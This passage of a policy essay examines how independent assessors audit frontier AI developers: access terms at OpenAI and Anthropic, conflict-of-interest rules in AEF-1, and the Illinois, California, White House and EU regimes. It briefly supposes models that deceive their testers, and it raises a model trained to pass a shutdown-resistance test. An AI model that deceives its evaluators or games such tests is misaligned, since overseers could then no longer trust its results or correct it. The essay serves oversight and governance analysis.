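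Apollo may talk to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This helps when assessors know whom to ask for, but not when an engineer they don't know of wants to report something without telling the company.

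Apollo also cannot publish something on an employee's word alone. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two days in October. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds, or it could ask OpenAI to confirm the statement in a formal *attestation*. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is sensible because the engineer may be wrong, and a statement the company has formally confirmed is better evidence than an informal remark. The right to report a refusal to confirm would also have helped Second Sight, whose investigator kept quiet about a Fujitsu engineer's admission after Post Office staff contradicted it. Its value to readers depends on how much Apollo can reveal about what it asked OpenAI to confirm. Readers would be alarmed by "OpenAI declined to confirm that a monitor was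 off for two days", but "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring" would tell them little.

Asking for an attestation can also reveal which employee talked to the assessor. If only three people worked on the monitor, OpenAI can probably guess who it was. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Their account does not prove this, but colleagues who believe it have a reason to keep quiet. Apollo's right to report a refusal protects Apollo's credibility but does not protect the engineer's job. Assessors could reduce the risk by collecting questions from many conversations and sending them to OpenAI together, without saying which came from staff and which from documents.

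### What readers may see

The table compares the summer monitoring exercise with two of the November agreements and with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which METR published on 5 November.

| Arrangement | Length | Contact with employees | What the company may redact | May the assessor disclose that redactions affected the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | 3 weeks | Some technical staff | Sensitive information | Not independently |
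| METR at Anthropic, August to October | 11 weeks | Interviews with relevant staff | Any non-public information | Yes |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | People OpenAI selects | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | The published terms mention none | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

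Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that a released model deceived its testers in 1% of cases and an internal one did so in 20%, the public would learn only about the 1%. That would be a poor guide to the risk inside the company, where the internal model might already be writing code. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear its complaints about access. The committee would therefore see both numbers, even if they might embarrass managers, but readers still have to trust it to act on them.

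METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company can remove even when the assessor is free to reach its own conclusions. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic provided figures on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

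Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether the findings depended on what was missing. It added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. METR explains, in a text reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

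The problem is worst for METR's forecast. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in the result. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. If outside experts had been able to read it, they might have settled some of METR's doubts or found new ones.

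In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a good argument against publishing the evidence in full, but a much weaker one against letting a second group read the complete report under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agrees. Such a back-check would reveal almost nothing to rivals.

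Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast, but a regulator might see it as a reason to intervene, so it is hard to guess which finding Anthropic would have preferred. Nothing suggests that it tried to influence the finding, and McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions.

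METR measured the speed-up, but Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold it wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, and McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against the policy.

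McCandlish also said that METR's work began well before Anthropic's promised programme of embedded evaluators and was separate from it. METR's terms are therefore not a reliable guide to those the embedded evaluators will get. The idea of embedding evaluators came from Anthropic, but OpenAI seems to have been the first to do it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

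### Why the two sides signed

OpenAI has given fairly consistent reasons for inviting outside assessors. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it said that outside assessments help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. In November 2026 it added that assessors with deeper access could uncover failures it had not anticipated. Its announcements give less prominence to its reason for limiting that access. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

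The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR works with several competing developers, and in August it disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. But OpenAI lets its own employees use Slack, even though they too could take what they know to rivals. The risk of leaks justifies secure devices and strict confidentiality for assessors, but it is a weak reason to make an assessor who has accepted both get permission to talk to an engineer.

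OpenAI also told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. This did not persuade critics, and former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, according to thezvi.

The assessors did not claim to have received what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It agreed to the pilot because the pilot offers information that outside evaluators have generally not had, and because it and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step. It wants the same access as an employee to all relevant data, logs and documents, even when a developer would rather hide them. It also considered OpenAI's permission to publish the terms essential.

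Earlier access is very useful even with these limits. Until recently, companies called in outsiders after training, shortly before a model's release, when it was too late to watch misbehaviour develop. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, has argued that only training data can show whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown.

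An assessor might refuse a contract that allows only a weak audit because such an audit can make the developer look more open than it is. But a single assessor has little power to demand better terms, because the developer can sign with another. If Apollo had refused, OpenAI would still have had three assessors to announce. Assessors would have more bargaining power if they agreed on conditions below which none of them would work. Few groups can do this kind of audit, which makes such an agreement easier to reach and harder for a developer to ignore.

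### METR's money and its reviews

METR depends on donors instead of clients. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to its donation page, METR cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. The rule does not mention a developer's outside investors, who may have more to gain from a mild report than its staff do.

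Developers also give METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units by which they charge for use. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A limit on income from one client could miss this support. Suppose an auditor receives $35 million a year in donations and $5 million worth of free use from one developer. Under a rule that counts only fees, its income from that developer would be zero. With the free use included, the developer provides 12.5% of the auditor's resources, which is within the range that begins to raise concern in other professions.

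METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence that it will not soften its reports to keep this access. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined this argument using some non-public material. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey, and thought that Anthropic had overlooked one way in which AI could substantially speed up research.

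Three months later Anthropic brought METR in for the 11-week assessment and gave it what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This suggests that *r* in the incentive inequality, the gain in future work from softening a report, was small or even negative. But it is one review at one company, and it did not stop a release, so a developer may be much less forgiving of a report that blocks a launch.

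### AEF-1 and its loopholes

Assessors have begun to write a common standard that would strengthen their bargaining position. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a 19-page set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. An evaluator using AEF-1 must disclose conflicts of interest, and the developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. A checklist has more specific questions about jobs and shareholdings.

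On 28 November the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published a post arguing that the forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry, through wealthy donors and through staff who move between the two. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, but this did not reassure him. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, leaves the company to evaluate it, and negotiates a job there while he writes the report. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

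His criticism about jobs fits the text closely. The relevant question is whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or will start there next month can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before an author submitted a paper as relevant.

One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the autumn assessment, yet METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment on AEF-1's checklist. The answer was correct, and Bak-Coleman objects that the question allowed it. His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures page, so METR revealed something the question did not require. AEF-1's general rule on disclosing relevant conflicts arguably does require it. The standard is therefore better than its checklist,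 but a busy evaluator is more likely to fill in the checklist than to think about the general rule.

In another case, METR relied on the AEF-1 checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. The checklist did not mention that a METR employee who worked on the report had previously worked at OpenAI. His earlier job does not show that he was biased, and he may have known better than anyone where to look, but readers needed to know about it to judge for themselves.

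Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1's rule against control applies only to the developer under evaluation, so it would allow OpenAI to control a group that evaluates Anthropic. AEF-1 does require evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, so Goodfire would have to report Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman also acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The gap in the rule still matters because a rival's money could encourage an unfairly harsh report.

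He makes two further objections that better questions about staff would not fix. Donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and an evaluator may want to be invited back, a pressure AEF-1 cannot remove. The donor problem has a fairly simple remedy, since an evaluator could require large donors to declare such investments. The wish to be invited back is harder to address because every evaluator that relies on invitations has it, so readers would learn nothing new from its disclosure.

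He also notes that medical journal editors cover conflicts of interest in about a page, but this complaint carries less weight because AEF-1 also covers access and publication, which takes more space. His criticism that AEF-1 cites mainly work on AI and ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields is fair, because those fields have already written rules that would close several of these loopholes.

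### Rules that would exclude someone

AEF-1's rules on staff mostly require disclosure, and the experiments on biased experts give little reason to think that disclosure alone makes a report accurate. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, and require a cooling-off period for auditors who move between working for a developer and auditing it.

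These rules would affect the cases in Bak-Coleman's post differently. The ban on equity would not cover an evaluator who had given his shares to his sister. A cooling-off period, if long enough, could have kept the former OpenAI employee from working on METR's report. The limit on income would do little to reduce an unpaid evaluator's dependence on access. None of the three rules would clearly cover someone who is only discussing a job, so a contract should separately require that evaluator to report the talks and withdraw from the assessment.

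Strict exclusions can weaken an audit team when so few people can do the work. If a team of six includes two former employees of the developer, removing both may leave no one who understands the training system. Under the conflict rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a panel member with a relevant commercial tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on recommendations that the tie affects. An AI audit team could likewise let a former employee explain the developer's systems and search its logs, while someone without such ties judges the evidence and signs the conclusion.

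That arrangement works only if the team has someone without such ties who can understand the evidence. It also does not answer Bak-Coleman's hardest objection. An assessor with no shares, no former colleagues at the company and no plans to work there would still need the developer's permission to come back, unless someone else could grant access.

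## Laws and government bodies that oversee AI developers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a developer's model and appoint the people who test it. The American laws and agreements of 2026 are weaker. Illinois, California and the White House all want outsiders to check developers' work, but they let each developer choose its own checkers. The table shows who does each job.

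| Job | Illinois | California | White House Accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | The developer, on topics the law lists | Auditors, who propose their methods to a state agency | The companies, in regular meetings | EU law and a code of practice |
| Gathers evidence | An outside auditor | An outside auditor, if the developer wants one | The company's own team, then an outside auditor | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints |
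| Judges it | The auditor, then a court if the state sues | The auditor | The auditor and a committee of the company's board | The Commission |
| Imposes consequences | A court, at the Attorney General's request | Nobody | The company | The Commission |
| Appoints and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer | The company | The Commission |
| Reviews the auditor | Nobody | The state agency or the accountancy board | Nobody | The Commission, whose decisions the EU courts can review |

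### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own promises

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations.

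The auditor reports whether a developer has substantially met its duties, but does not decide whether a model is safe. Those duties include following the developer's own "frontier AI framework", which explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The Act lists ten topics that each developer's framework must address, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

Under the Act, a careful developer can face a penalty that a less careful one avoids. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that helps with more than 5 in 1,000 attack requests, and another sets its limit at 50. If both release models that help with 10, only the first has broken its framework, and the state can seek a penalty. The first company could also raise its limit to 50, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Publishing the change may embarrass the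 company, but the Act sets no minimum standard that would prevent it.

The Act addresses some common conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which also lists any conflicts among the audit staff. But the developer hires an auditor every year and may keep hiring the same one, so an auditor still has a reason to consider how its findings could affect next year's contract. The Act also has no cooling-off period.

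Auditors get a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. None of OpenAI's assessors has a right this strong. However, the developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave a second auditor with very little to check.

The Act also protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal officials or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the outside auditor as a recipient. An engineer who tells the auditor about a skipped test may therefore have less protection than one who tells the Attorney General, although other whistleblower laws might still protect that engineer.

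Another weakness is that the developer redacts the audit report before the state sees it. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Under the Act, the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted copy, even on request. Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation. The office could perhaps obtain the full report during a lawsuit, but it may need that report to decide whether to sue.

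A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The money goes into a special fund in the Attorney General's name. If the Attorney General's office can spend it on its own work, the office has a small financial reason to bring cases. This is a much milder problem than a mayor keeping part of the fines he imposes, because the sums are modest and a judge decides the penalty.

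Auditors may be hard to find. The Illinois Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no agreed standards. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the profession Illinois described does not exist. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI backed the law. Their support doesn't show that the law is weak, but companies would find it easy to support an audit against standards they write themselves.

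### California: rules for auditors

California's two new laws regulate auditors more closely than Illinois does, but don't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency must publish its criteria by January 2028, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants propose their own tests and methods. The agency takes advice from working groups that must include both engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

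The agency must consider whether a verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. This requirement could be important for non-profits such as METR, which rely on developers for access. If the agency reads the phrase broadly, few experienced evaluators may qualify, but a narrow reading will still allow verifiers to depend on developers for access.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor records. Each verifier will report every year on its methods and changes in its funding. However, the agency has no duty to repeat any of the verifiers' tests.

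AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 2029 nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, for example, would probably not count, because it did not test compliance with a law.

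The rules for audits that do count are stricter than the AEF-1 checklist that METR used. Auditors may not seek or discuss a job with the company while they are auditing it. Anyone who worked on the subject of the audit as an employee of the company must wait 12 months before auditing it, and no firm may audit a system it helped to build. If these rules had applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator who was discussing a job there would have had to give up either the talks or the audit.

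An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining the company they had audited for 12 months afterwards. The final version dropped this, so an auditor can apply for a job there as soon as they submit their report. Patent examiners favoured firms that only later hired them, so a ban on job talks during the audit will probably miss much of this kind of favouritism. A longer ban could deter people from becoming auditors.

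The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the company, so outsiders may not see any misconduct to report. The audit firm's own staff are more likely to notice it, and the law forbids the firm to punish them for reporting it. This protection is valuable, since a source inside KPMG exposed the leaks there, but it does not replace routine back-checks.

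The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, but two firms doing the same AI audit could face different investigators with different ideas of misconduct.

The registry may also be expensive for small auditors. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $250,000 a year. That is close to the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the lowest cost of a short frontier audit. The state could lower these fees by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

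### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers as voluntary. A company puts controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the company's board makes sure problems get fixed.

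The board committee is a sensible addition because it can receive an unwelcome finding without relying on the managers the finding concerns. But its members still owe their duties to the company, and the Post Office's directors had similar reasons to protect their company's reputation. The Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government.

The companies will also meet to agree on standards and best practices. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter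 entry rules, but she is right about the gap, which would let a company hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them.

OpenAI's November assessment programme, which the company links to the Accord, is more demanding in some ways, because some of its assessors can publish findings. But their contracts give them that right, and another signatory could offer its auditor much less.

According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually. If Congress copied the steps unchanged, it would make audits compulsory without making them more independent.

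### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act gives the Commission much stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can fine a company that refuses access.

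The Commission published draft rules for these evaluations on 12 March 2026. According to Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the rules would let the Commission demand a model's weights, inspect the computers that run it and use every level of access that the company's own employees have. Altman promised outside evaluators similar access in September, but the Commission would not need his consent. It could also make a company switch off logging that tracked the evaluation, so that the company could not learn the test questions.

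The rules on experts are weaker. The Commission would consider whether an expert had shared owners, managers, staff, resources or contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months. Uuk, who works for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, objects that these criteria leave out research grants, free computing and seats on advisory boards. The Commission would only have to take the criteria into account, and experts would not have to declare their conflicts. By contrast, the EU's food safety agency asks its experts to declare interests from the previous five years.

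Uuk accepts that strict rules could leave the Commission with too few experts, so he proposes letting people who have just left AI companies work as evaluators until August 2028, when tougher limits on past ties would begin. Current ties would disqualify an expert throughout, and evaluators could not join a developer for 12 months after an appointment. This is a reasonable compromise while expertise is scarce. Some evaluators may still be loyal to a former employer, but the 12-month wait gives them less reason to favour a developer in the hope of a job there.

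The Commission investigates, judges the evidence and imposes the penalty, much like the hypothetical Model Safety Office. Before it fines a developer, it has to share its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU competition law has combined investigation and judgment this way for decades, so the arrangement is workable. But if the Commission wrongly cleared a model, the case would never reach the court, as with the Model Safety Office.

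Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and the draft would require the Commission to hear their views before closing the case. Uuk wants civil society groups and independent researchers to be able to submit evidence too. He also wants the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, because the draft has no rule on publishing results. Without published results, outsiders could not tell a thorough evaluation that found nothing from a superficial one.

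The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, roughly 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

### Who can stop a model

The Commission can also ask a developer under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The article requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate", which sets no clear level of evidence. To require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, however, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation. The Commission would probably need good evidence to defend a withdrawal in court, but a published threshold would let developers know in advance what it must prove.

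The developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. This works better when the model is dangerous than when the withdrawal was a mistake, because a developer that wins a year later may have already lost its customers.

Under the draft rules, the Commission could order *interim measures*, such as keeping a model off the market before the investigation is complete. Uuk reads the draft as allowing this only before formal proceedings begin. He calls the limit arbitrary, and it does seem badly placed. If investigators discovered an urgent danger three months into a case, the Commission would have a better reason to act than it had at the start. Uuk also wants the Commission to confirm that interim measures apply to models people already use. A wider power would need the limits that courts place on other emergency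 holds, especially an expiry date and a separate reviewer.

In the United States, the Illinois Act, California's two audit laws and the Accord give officials no power to halt a model because of a bad audit. Illinois comes closest with a rule that, from 2027, bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement about its ownership and contacts and pays a fee. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. The rule does not let the state judge whether a model is safe.

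This leaves the developer to decide whether to release a model, as was the case when UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra. Public criticism, customers and the risk of lawsuits may still influence that decision, but they will have less influence if the worst findings remain secret.

### What an audit is worth in court

A law can also reward a developer for passing an audit. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

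That presumption could have been valuable to developers. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of a $1 billion lawsuit, and certification lowers its chance of losing from 50% to 30%. The certificate is then worth 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for lenient certifiers, and certifiers competing for clients would have had a reason to be lenient. The bill included conflict-of-interest rules and would have let certifiers withdraw a certificate, but a certifier that withdrew one would have risked losing the client.

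A fair argument for the presumption was that it would have encouraged developers to submit to audits that no law required, while still letting an injured person try to prove that the developer had been careless. The presumption would have been safer if developers had not chosen their own certifiers.

The final law avoids most of the problem. It treats an audit that followed a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This applies whether or not the developer passed, so an audit could help either side. A developer might cite its audit as evidence of care, and an injured person might cite a warning in the same audit that the developer ignored. The second possibility could put some developers off voluntary audits, or lead them to ask for narrow ones. The law also allows the verifier to accept market-rate fees, but not a fee that depends on the result.

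### Government testers that need an invitation

UK AISI is part of Britain's science department, and its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Both test unreleased models largely by agreement with the developers, and neither can fine a developer for a bad result.

This position has advantages. The institutes don't need fees from developers, and they can draw on secret government knowledge about hackers and weapons. Like the NTSB, they cannot punish a company, so a developer has less reason to hide a flaw from them. Being inside government also helps when a finding affects other organisations. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's cyber security agency could quickly advise organisations on their defences.

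The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, while government AI safety institutes generally have to ask for it. A developer that expects a bad result can therefore offer less time for testing or an older model. Ministers can also change an institute's purpose without a new law. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the added job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly had to both promote and oversee its industry, although it had far more power over that industry than CAISI has over AI developers.

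Federal policy on testing has been just as changeable. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order reviving government review of frontier models before release, 17 months after he had abolished an earlier system. The order set a 30-day review, down from 90 days in a draft. An adviser cited by PPC Land said Trump had delayed signing the 90-day version after objections from the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

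Thirty days include about 21 working days, just above the 20 that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. That may be enough to test a model once, but it leaves almost no time for the developer to fix a serious flaw and the testers to retest the model.

A legislature could keep most of the advantages by giving the institutes a legal right to test models and leaving penalties to another body. Developers might become less open in informal conversations, but a right of access matters most when a developer does not want to cooperate, and such a developer would share little informally anyway.

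### An inspector of auditors

None of the American regimes has a body that routinely repeats auditors' work. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend could repeat a sample of AI audits and publish the results. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't need the goodwill of the audit firms it inspects.

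The SEC appoints the board of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and approves its budget. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will, and the president can now dismiss SEC commissioners. The PCAOB survived the 2025 attempt to abolish it, but an inspector of AI auditors with the same structure would depend on the same politicians.

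Repeating 20% of audits also poses practical problems. If seven developers each had one Illinois audit per year, the inspector would repeat only one or two. It would still need people as skilled as the auditors, and would have to hire them from the same small group. The inspector could spend less by repeating only the most important test from every audit. California's agency could begin this way if the legislature gave it the staff and the right to see the evidence, since it will already have the power to suspend verifiers.

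### Who could pay and choose

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference and would switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

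The money would easily cover even the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. But developers would contribute voluntarily, and Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money, so whoever runs the fund might hesitate to choose an assessor that all the donors disliked. Basing contributions on capital spending is also awkward, because a developer that rents its computers would pay less than one that buys them.

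A *levy* avoids the first problem because developers cannot withdraw it. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering its Act. The fee doesn't pay the auditors, but a legislature could extend it to do so. The money would then pass through a government, which could cut the auditors' budget after an embarrassing report. Setting the budget by a formula in law would make this harder, though a later legislature could change the formula.

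*Payment by insurers* has a longer history. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. An insurer wants an accurate report because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. A start-up called AIUC already combines insurance and certification for AI agents. Desai reports that it has joined with the American accountants' institute to offer assessments that include new tests every quarter.

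But an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it covers. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an AI catastrophe costs $50 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the damage and has little reason to pay for a thorough search for that risk. Boilers also exploded often enough for insurers to learn what an explosion cost. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be too global and interconnected for ordinary insurance, and they think insurers would need the support of strong liability laws. Insurers seem better suited to paying for audits of common failures, such as an agent that leaks customers' data.

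The last proposal would have a *third party assign the auditor*. It has the best evidence, from Gujarat and Italy, and could work with any of the three sources of money. Developers could reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to people they had not vetted. To address this, they could be allowed to reject an auditor for a specific security reason, and the third party would decide whether the reason was good enough. The shortage of auditors is harder to solve than this objection.

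The Illinois Act requires a developer to retain an independent auditor but doesn't forbid the developer from letting someone else choose the auditor, so Illinois could try this arrangement without changing its law.
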